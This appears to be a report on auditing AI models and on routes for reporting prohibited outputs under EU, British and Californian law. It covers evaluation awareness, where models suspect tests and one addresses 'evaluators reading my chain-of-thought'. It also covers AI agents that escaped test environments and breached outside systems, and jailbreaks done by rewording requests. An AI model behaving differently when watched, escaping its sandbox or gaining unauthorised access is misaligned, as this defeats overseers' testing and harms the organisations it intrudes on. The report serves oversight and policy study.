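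Auditors also depend on employees who know where the problems are. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

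Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The public accounts don't settle who is right, and a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information but apply it too harshly. The three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, an auditor at OpenAI may find it harder to get candid answers, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

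### When a model suspects a test

Even an independent auditor with good access can get a misleading result if the model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

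Apollo Research had a similar problem with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved much less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, which made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real. It once wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in the reasoning that testers use to understand a model's decisions.

A model may suspect it is being tested and still answer as it would have anyway. These evaluations tested for misconduct such as deception, so the figures could be quite different for a plain request for song lyrics.

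A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects clean results much more than failures. If the model gives out a nerve agent recipe while suspecting a test, it has still released the recipe. If it refuses 1,000 times, the auditor also wants to know how it behaves when it suspects nothing. When 96 percent of runs show signs of suspicion, only about 40 of those 1,000 refusals come from runs without any. Those 40 runs alone can rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for all 1,000. They may also not be typical, and a model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

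Auditors face the same difficulty as developers, and they can't solve it by repeating the developer's test and getting the same clean result. They need to compare the result with real use. For Halden's app, an auditor could take a random sample of real requests to undress someone and count how many produced a forbidden image. If the share is much higher than in Halden's tests, either the tests used easier requests or the app behaved differently during them. Rerunning the sampled requests under test conditions would help separate the two explanations.

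This comparison requires usage logs, which the developer controls. Apollo Research's pilot includes a similar check: the team will examine whether OpenAI's models tried to undermine their safeguards during the company's internal use. Outsiders without logs can make their tests look more natural. A charity that sends a holiday photograph and a casually worded request from an ordinary account may be harder to recognise as a tester than a laboratory that sends thousands of standard prompts.

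## How does a finding reach a regulator, and is the tester protected?

A tester with a documented finding must decide where to send it. The developer can fix the model fastest, but only an authority or a court can force a fix, and few authorities have to answer a complaint from an outsider. The table lists the main routes in the EU and in California, where a 2025 law, SB 53, covers the most powerful AI models.

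| Route | Who may use it | What it must contain | Must the recipient respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report to the developer | Anyone | Whatever the developer's form asks for | Generally no |
| Public disclosure | Anyone | Nothing in particular | No |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | The reasons for suspecting it | The authority must take it into account, but owes no decision |
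| EU data protection complaint | The person whose data is involved | What happened to the data | Yes, with news of progress or the outcome within three months |
| Complaint to the AI Office by a company that builds on the model | Only such a company | The model provider's contact point, the facts, the rules at issue and the reasons | No fixed deadline |
| Warning from the EU's scientific panel | A majority of the panel | The provider's contact point, the facts and the reasons | Yes, within two weeks |
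| Incident report under SB 53 | Developers must; the public may | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The state must review developers' reports and may review the public's |
| Serious incident report under the AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | What happened and possible corrective measures | No fixed deadline |
| Whistleblowing in the EU | People who learn of a breach through their work | Information about the breach | National authorities normally give feedback within three months |

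### Telling the developer or the public

Reporting to the developer first usually makes sense, partly because the EU nudification ban requires a company that knows about misuse to correct it. The company may not reply, though. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a way to contact them, but does not require them to answer.

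Testers also send some reports to programmes that don't accept them. Many companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws, but when OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded reports about the content of the model's answers and directed them to a separate form. OpenAI later offered rewards for jailbreaks that unlock dangerous biological information, but required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. A tester who accepts such terms may get the flaw fixed quickly but lose the freedom to publish the finding.

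Testers can publish a finding without anyone's permission, and doing so can quickly attract a regulator's attention. It can also teach other people the method, and the developer may change the model before an official has reproduced the result. Security researchers often handle this by giving the company a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publishing when it expires. That is a long time to leave a weakness open if it lets people make fake nudes of real people.

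### Complaints in Europe

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain, so the charity in the Halden example needs no special status. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but the charity can't require it to investigate.

Data protection law gives complainants more rights. If a chatbot discloses a woman's home address, she can complain to her national data protection authority, and she can go to court if the authority tells her nothing for three months. She can also authorise a suitable nonprofit to act for her. A tester who discovers the leak can't bring the complaint independently, so the tester would first have to find the woman and contact her, as a stranger, about her own address.

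Findings about copyright rarely go to a regulator. The tester can tell the rights holder, such as a songwriter, who can sue. Developers that signed the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must give rights holders a contact point for complaints.

A company that builds its product on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. It may have much better evidence than a charity, because it has its own users' logs and knows which filters it added. But it may keep quiet, because the complaint would reveal that its own product made prohibited releases, and because it may depend on the provider for access to the model.

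The scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send a formal warning called a qualified alert, for example about a model that poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the members to support the alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office can ask for more information, and once the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

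The panel can also seek evidence that outsiders can't get. If a third of the members agree, the expert leading a task can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a developer. The expert must show that the work can't go ahead without the documents, and the Office may refuse if it considers the demand unnecessary or disproportionate.

Outsiders can't send an alert. The panel may hold a hearing with interested parties if at least three members ask for one, so a charity would first have to interest some of the experts. The experts are paid only for tasks that the AI Office requested, so apparently they aren't paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative. A charity might persuade them with a method for getting nerve agent instructions from a widely used model, but probably not with a weak filter in one image app.

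### What developers have to report

Outsiders' reports would matter less if developers had to report their own failures. California's SB 53 requires some developers to do this, but it covers very few prohibited releases. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

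The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

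A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

Fake nudes, song lyrics and leaked addresses therefore fall outside the reporting duty, as do most releases of weapons instructions. Suppose a model gives a tester a working recipe for a nerve agent, and the tester puts it in a sealed annex. The recipe may create a catastrophic risk, but the developer has nothing to report because nobody has come to harm. The law also disregards the risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model.

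New York and Illinois have copied this definition, according to LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law. The institute notes that three of the four categories require actual harm, which it calls a very high bar for a basic reporting duty.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which tested the definition. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered the breach below the reporting threshold, but LawAI thinks the legal answer is far from clear. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described the reporting duty in its original, narrow form, so the duty had apparently not yet changed.

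Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but they have to explain why the incident qualifies, which a tester reporting a fake nude can't do. Outsiders can't easily learn what developers have reported either, because California exempts the reports from its public records law. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

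A finding that isn't an incident may still be useful under SB 53. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must follow their own published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and must not make materially misleading statements about them. If a company commits in its framework to strong safeguards against weapons instructions, and a tester gets past them by simply rewording a request, the finding could be evidence that the company broke its commitment. The tester can write to the state's Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

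The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights as well as death and other serious harm. A powerful model's production of fake nudes of many people might therefore qualify. Signatories of the safety chapter of the Code of Practice have 15 days to make an initial report of such a breach. But among general-purpose models, the duty covers only those with systemic risk, so if Halden's model is less powerful, Halden doesn't have to report the charity's finding.

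Older laws fill some of the gaps. In the EU, a company that suffers a personal data breach must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Lawyers may dispute, though, whether it is a breach of security when a chatbot's answer includes an address the model memorised. American online services must report apparent child abuse images to a national clearinghouse once they know about them.

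### Employees who know about a failure

Employees may know about failures that no outside test would reveal, but SB 53's new protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who maintains a nudity filter would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees, including those who report a violation of SB 53.

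A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's decision to retaliate, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

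The law's list of recipients does not include external auditors, so an employee who tells METR about a faulty safeguard would need protection from another law or from METR's agreement with the company. The dispute over Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI makes this a practical concern.

EU whistleblower law now covers breaches of the AI Act and protects a wider group, including contractors and former staff, from retaliation connected with their work. The charity's tester doesn't work for Halden, so the law probably wouldn't stop Halden from closing her account or suing her.

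### The legal risks of testing

Most developers' terms of service forbid users from bypassing safeguards or requesting the material that a tester needs to request. The company can close the tester's account, and the conversation history may be lost too. A lawsuit for breach of contract is less likely, but a single letter from a lawyer might lead a small charity to abandon a test.

Computer misuse law is a smaller risk for someone who only types prompts into an ordinary account. The main American statute punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The risk grows if the company bans a tester who then returns under another name. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not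 to charge good-faith security research, but a test for song lyrics or fake nudes may not count as security research. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, as passed in 1990, has no defence for good-faith research.

Possession offences are the most serious danger for testers. In Britain, making or possessing a child abuse image is a crime even if the image comes from an AI model (UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). A tester who asks a model for such an image to check that it refuses may have committed the offence if the model produces one. Developers have the same problem. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for this material, and so can't tell whether their safeguards work. An international team needs legal advice in each country because American and British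 laws on these images differ (Gullon-Scott, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, 2026).

### Safe harbours and shared flaw reports

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing that follows published rules. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or that suspended researchers could have a proper appeal, because a company can't easily distinguish a tester from an attacker. Some companies already protected security researchers, but such a promise protects them less if the company alone decides who acted in good faith.

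A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, and a centre to pass each report to everyone it affects. The centre would help because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a tester who tells only one company leaves its competitors' users exposed.

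Developers have accepted parts of these proposals. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to after launch. The evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise is close to the 2024 proposal, but it would not protect a charity that tests an image app through an ordinary account.

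In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can choose to adopt. There has been less progress towards a common report form, and the forms that Longpre and colleagues compared in 2026 still differed widely.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that attackers would pose as researchers. Vetting reduces this risk, but it costs money and may exclude people without a university affiliation. If the company promised to protect only testing, it could still act against anyone who used the results to cause harm. Developers also have reason to worry that a shared reporting centre would spread working jailbreaks before every company had fixed its model. The centre could delay sharing the sensitive details, but someone would have to decide who receives them first.

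No company can waive the criminal law on child abuse images. For those, testers need a defence from the state.

### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025, the British government announced that it would let approved organisations test whether AI models can produce child abuse images. The possible testers named in the government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* are AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds such images online. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

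The scheme's legal basis is in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. These sections let a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, but don't authorise anyone directly. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, and the minister can then authorise particular testers without returning to Parliament. In its memorandum, the government defends this arrangement on the grounds that the technology and the list of testers will change quickly.

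The defence could cover more than child abuse images. An earlier version of the bill dealt only with tools for making those images, but the final list of offences includes extreme pornography and creating, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without consent. A tester could investigate whether someone built a model to make such material, or whether an ordinary model can be made to produce it.

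Regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a crime punishable by a fine to break them, and allow the minister to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They may also charge fees to recover the government's costs. The Act leaves the conditions to be settled later, including how testers must store or destroy what they generate and whether they must report failures to a regulator.

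Authorisation would not protect a tester from liability under the Computer Misuse Act, which is not on the list of offences, or stop a developer from enforcing its terms of service. These sections also don't oblige developers to test their models or give a tester access. When the government announced the plan, some campaigners argued that it should do more, as the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports.

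The power to make regulations took effect on 29 June 2026, but ministers did not appear to have used it by early December. Until they do, nobody can rely on the new defence. A charity that suspects a model of producing child abuse images can report its suspicion to the police or the IWF, but should not try to confirm it with a prompt.

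## What can European regulators do with a finding?

The AI Office can do far more with a finding than the tester who sent it, but its powers depend on which rule the finding concerns. The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots or image apps. The Digital Services Act adds duties for online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

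| | Duties on general-purpose models | Ban on nudification tools | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The company that supplies the model | Companies that supply a tool, and organisations or professionals that use one to make the images | Very large online platforms and search engines |
| What a prohibited output shows | The safeguards may be inadequate | Part of the breach, if others can reproduce it | The company may have missed or neglected a risk |
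| Who enforces the rule | The AI Office | The AI Office or a national authority | The European Commission |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover | 6 percent of turnover |

### Why the output is rarely the offence

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These extra duties, which Euronews (2026) describes as compelling companies to identify and mitigate risks to society at large, do not forbid a model from giving any particular answer.

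Suppose a tester gets nerve agent instructions from a leading chatbot by rewording a request it had refused. To fine the developer, the AI Office has to show something about the developer's conduct, not just that the chatbot wrote the instructions. It could show, for instance, that the company never tested reworded requests, or that the company knew about the weakness and launched anyway. The developer may reply that it followed the Code of Practice, which most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed. The two sides would then argue over whether the developer kept its promises under the Code.

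The AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and signatories of the Code's copyright chapter promise proportionate safeguards against infringing outputs. If a signatory's model outputs a page of copyrighted lyrics, that shows the safeguards failed at least once, but the songwriter will usually do better in court than through a regulator.

This part of the Act contains no general duty to prevent dangerous answers from less powerful models. A small model that gives out home addresses is a matter for a data protection authority, but there may be no rule that applies if it explains how to build a bomb.

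### From a question to a fine

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out how the Commission will test general-purpose models and bring cases against their suppliers. The AI Office normally starts by requesting information. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined for refusing a request, giving a misleading answer or blocking an evaluation, even if it has committed no other breach.

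The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. In the nerve agent case, it would probably ask for the test results on chemical weapons, the filter's error rates and any earlier reports of the same weakness.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

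If the Commission demands access, it must specify what the company has to provide, by what means and by when. The demand can cover the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a conversation. It can extend to everything the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a company can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

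Few outside auditors have negotiated anything like this. For example, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach could not query the main model involved. The Commission itself had to rely on persuasion until August 2026. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the tests, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A company that could read the prompts might block those exact wordings or send the inspectors to a better-guarded model. Switching off the logs won't stop a model from recognising a test by its wording. It will also remove a record that could later settle a dispute about what the model answered, so the inspectors need to keep detailed records of their own.

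#### Who may test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. When it assesses their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider contracts with the company under evaluation, or with any other model provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

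A recent contract counts against an expert but doesn't automatically exclude them. For example, Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI would remain relevant for at least a year after it ended, even if the Commission wanted Apollo to test a Google model. The company under evaluation can object to an expert who fails the criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if a material change puts the expert's independence in serious doubt or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

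#### Urgent cases

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and these may include keeping a model off the market. It can do so only if it makes a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence would establish one if unrebutted. There must also be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A new model that gives working nerve agent instructions to anyone who rewords a request might well meet this test, particularly if the Commission's own experts had reproduced the result, but one that recites song lyrics almost certainly would not.

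#### The company's defence

The Commission can request information and test the model before it opens proceedings. Opening proceedings notifies the company that it may be fined. If the evidence indicates a breach, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company has at least 21 days to reply and may request an extension. Its reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

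The company can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings, and mostly in redacted form. Anyone who voluntarily sends documents to the Commission, including a tester, is taken to agree that the company may get access to them under these rules. The Commission can ask the tester to identify the confidential parts, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the tester doesn't respond, the Commission may treat everything as non-confidential. A charity with dangerous prompts in a sealed annex should therefore prepare a redacted copy before it complains.

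If the company's defence fails, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also request that the company reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct was ongoing, that period starts when the conduct ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time spent in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if it relied on misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

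### What changed after the draft

The Commission published a draft of these rules in March 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, welcomed the powers over access, logging and interim measures. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) also lists the changes the institute wanted, most of which don't appear in the adopted text.

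| What the institute asked for | What the adopted regulation provides |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations | Experts must make a declaration, but nothing requires publication |
| The Commission removes experts who lose their independence | The Commission may end the appointment |
| Experts can't work for a model provider for 12 months afterwards | No such restriction |
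| Interim measures clearly cover models already on the market, and remain available during proceedings | The Commission can order them before proceedings; the text doesn't mention models already on the market |
| A complainant's identity is confidential by default | No specific rule |
| Clear grounds and limits for periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies | The text mentions these penalties but sets neither |
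| The Commission publishes summaries of evaluations, and outsiders can submit evidence during proceedings | No rule on either |
| Evaluations last longer for complex or risky models | The Commission decides case by case |
| Evaluators get versions with and without safeguards | The text doesn't name these versions, but the company must provide every element needed for the evaluation |

The clearest changes concern the experts. Uuk had complained that the draft didn't require them to declare conflicts of interest, although the Commission's rules for the scientific panel did. The adopted regulation requires them to do so and specifies when the Commission may end an appointment.

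Uuk also argued that the focus on contracts was too narrow, because research funding, free computing and advisory roles can also create dependence. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, considers employment in the pharmaceutical industry over the previous three years. But the institute accepted that AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than medicine. It proposed letting people move straight from AI companies into evaluation until August 2028, with stricter rules afterwards. This seems a sensible compromise, since an expert with no connection to the industry may never have worked with a leading model's internals.

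The lack of protection for complainants could do more to keep evidence from regulators. A business that depends on a developer's model already has reasons to keep quiet, and the developer could respond to a complaint by charging it more or cutting off its access. The business can ask the Commission to keep its name confidential, but it can't be sure in advance that the Commission will agree.

Testers may also learn little about what happens to their findings. The Commission could spend months evaluating a model, judge its safeguards adequate and close the case without publishing the results. Other testers would not know which weaknesses the Commission had checked.

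### A ban that comes closer to the output

The EU's nudification ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, applies to AI systems rather than models and makes a prohibited output more important to a regulator's case. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a tool built to undress people without their consent is unlawful because of its purpose. An authority could establish that purpose from the tool's advertising and design, without generating any images.

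For any other tool, the authority has to show that the forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and that the safeguards are inadequate. A tester's repeated results are directly relevant to the first requirement. The charity's 14 images from 20 attempts, for instance, are good evidence that the outcome is reproducible. They are weaker evidence about the safeguards, for which the authority still needs Halden's documents.

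According to the recitals, safeguards must also account for foreseeable ways around them. Halden couldn't defend a filter that fails whenever a user replaces "naked" with a common synonym. Which repairs are reasonable depends partly on how the company distributes its product, since it can't repair copies people have already downloaded.

The ban covers users only if they intend to make the forbidden material, and the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. A studio that makes fake nudes of an actress for profit could therefore breach the ban, but a teenager who makes one at home from a classmate's photograph would have to be dealt with under criminal or privacy law.

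#### Which authority takes the case

The AI Office is solely responsible for a tool's supplier in two main situations. The first is when the same company or corporate group made both the tool and its underlying general-purpose model. The second is when the tool is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine, as Grok is part of X. Certain regulated products and public bodies are exceptions. National authorities handle most other cases, including the typical nudification site built on a downloaded model.

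A national authority that suspects a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to assess it, giving the facts and the rules at issue. The Office has four months to report whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. A charity that complains gets no such deadline, so it might also try to interest its national authority in the finding.

The AI Office can inspect a company's premises and recover the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules. It must notify a country's national authority before it restricts or withdraws a product there.

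None of this had much visible effect in the first days. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but these sites should be the easiest cases to prove, since undressing people is their purpose. Regulators will probably find it harder to identify the operators and make them comply, especially if they are outside the EU, and a fine of 7 percent of turnover has little effect when nobody can identify the website's owner.

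The authorities also lack final guidance. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. When the Commission began enforcing the AI Act in August, it warned that results would also depend on member states properly designating and funding their authorities.

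### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler's law firm represents model providers, so he has a close view of the requests but also a stake in how demanding they appear. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that more than 30 companies worldwide received the requests.

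OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced more specific questions. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic then reported that one of its models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

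Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. In October it sent the companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that month that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

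By late November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

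These cases concern what AI agents did to other people's computers. They don't include any accusation that either company broke the AI Act because its chatbot gave a user forbidden material. The cases will show how quickly the AI Office can get documents and whether it is willing to demand access, but they won't settle how many answers about nerve agents, or what kind, would prove that a company's safeguards were inadequate.

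Some campaigners doubt that requests for information are enough. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urge EU leaders to enforce the rules fully. They want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also point out that the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to check. The same problem arises with prohibited releases. If a company writes that its filter stops 99 percent of requests for weapons instructions, the AI Office needs people who can test the filter as well as lawyers.

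Politics may also slow enforcement. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, Donald Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. Most companies with the most powerful models are American, so a large fine under the AI Act could provoke a similar response.

### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" on models that are not yet on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents were supposed to be in closed test environments but ended up on real networks.

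The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need an update if the exemption turned out to cover models that escape. Uuk, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent operates in the real world.

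The Commission may have a way around the exemption. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company would probably argue that the duty to assess risks applies only to models within the Act's scope, so the dispute would still depend on whether the exemption applies.

The Act allows the Commission to request a restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model, and the July regulation expressly mentions keeping a model off the market as an interim measure. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The legal texts don't support the first claim. He makes a stronger point that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model online, especially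 if its weights are available for download.

The dispute hardly affects findings about a public chatbot, which is plainly on the market. It could matter a great deal for auditors who work inside companies. If an auditor got nerve agent instructions from a model still in training, the company might claim the research exemption. Regulators could use the result more easily if the company later launched the model without fixing the weakness, because the result would be evidence of what the company knew.

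### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large service under the Digital Services Act. The strictest duties apply four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, so OpenAI has until about the end of December to comply.

OpenAI must then assess the systemic risks that arise from ChatGPT's design, functioning and use, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on elections, public health and children. OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

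These duties cover several kinds of prohibited release that the AI Act's rules on models largely leave out. Fake nudes, Holocaust denial and leaked home addresses can all be illegal under EU or national law, and a service that produces them on a large scale may pose a systemic risk. A single output proves little, because the Commission would want to know whether OpenAI had identified the risk, how it had estimated its size and whether its measures had worked. The Commission is already using the same law to investigate X over Grok.

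Outsiders may also be able to study ordinary use, which is usually the hardest thing for them to prove. Researchers who pass an official vetting process can request data from a very large service to study systemic risks. For example, a university team could request data on how often ChatGPT's filters block requests to sexualise a photograph and how often users then succeed by rewording them. OpenAI could seek changes to the team's request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness.

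#### What the yearly audit can add

OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, must agree not to do so for the following 12, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, they recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't.

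On paper, these auditors have much stronger rights than the ones OpenAI invited into its offices in 2026. A company can't refuse their audit or limit it to seven agreed questions, and it must publish the report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission receives the full report.

Earlier audits of social networks give less reason for confidence. If Vergnolle is right that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, then yearly audits did not get X to fill an obvious gap. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation that the Commission had opened before any company had published an audit report. The fine concerned matters such as misleading verification badges, not AI outputs, but it suggests that the Commission can find breaches without audits and can't count on audits to find them.

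The Act says little about what makes a risk assessment good enough. The company writes the list of risks, then chooses and pays the firm that checks it. An auditor can easily confirm that a company held the right meetings and produced a report. Showing that the report left out something important is much harder and more likely to upset the client.

An auditor of ChatGPT could add more by running its own tests and sampling real conversations under privacy controls. If the sample showed prohibited releases missing from OpenAI's risk assessment, the Commission would have evidence that almost no outside tester could collect. On the timetable that the first designated platforms followed, OpenAI's first audit would finish around the end of 2027, and the public would learn whether the auditor did this when the report came out, by about March 2028.

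## What do regulators in the United States, Britain and China do?

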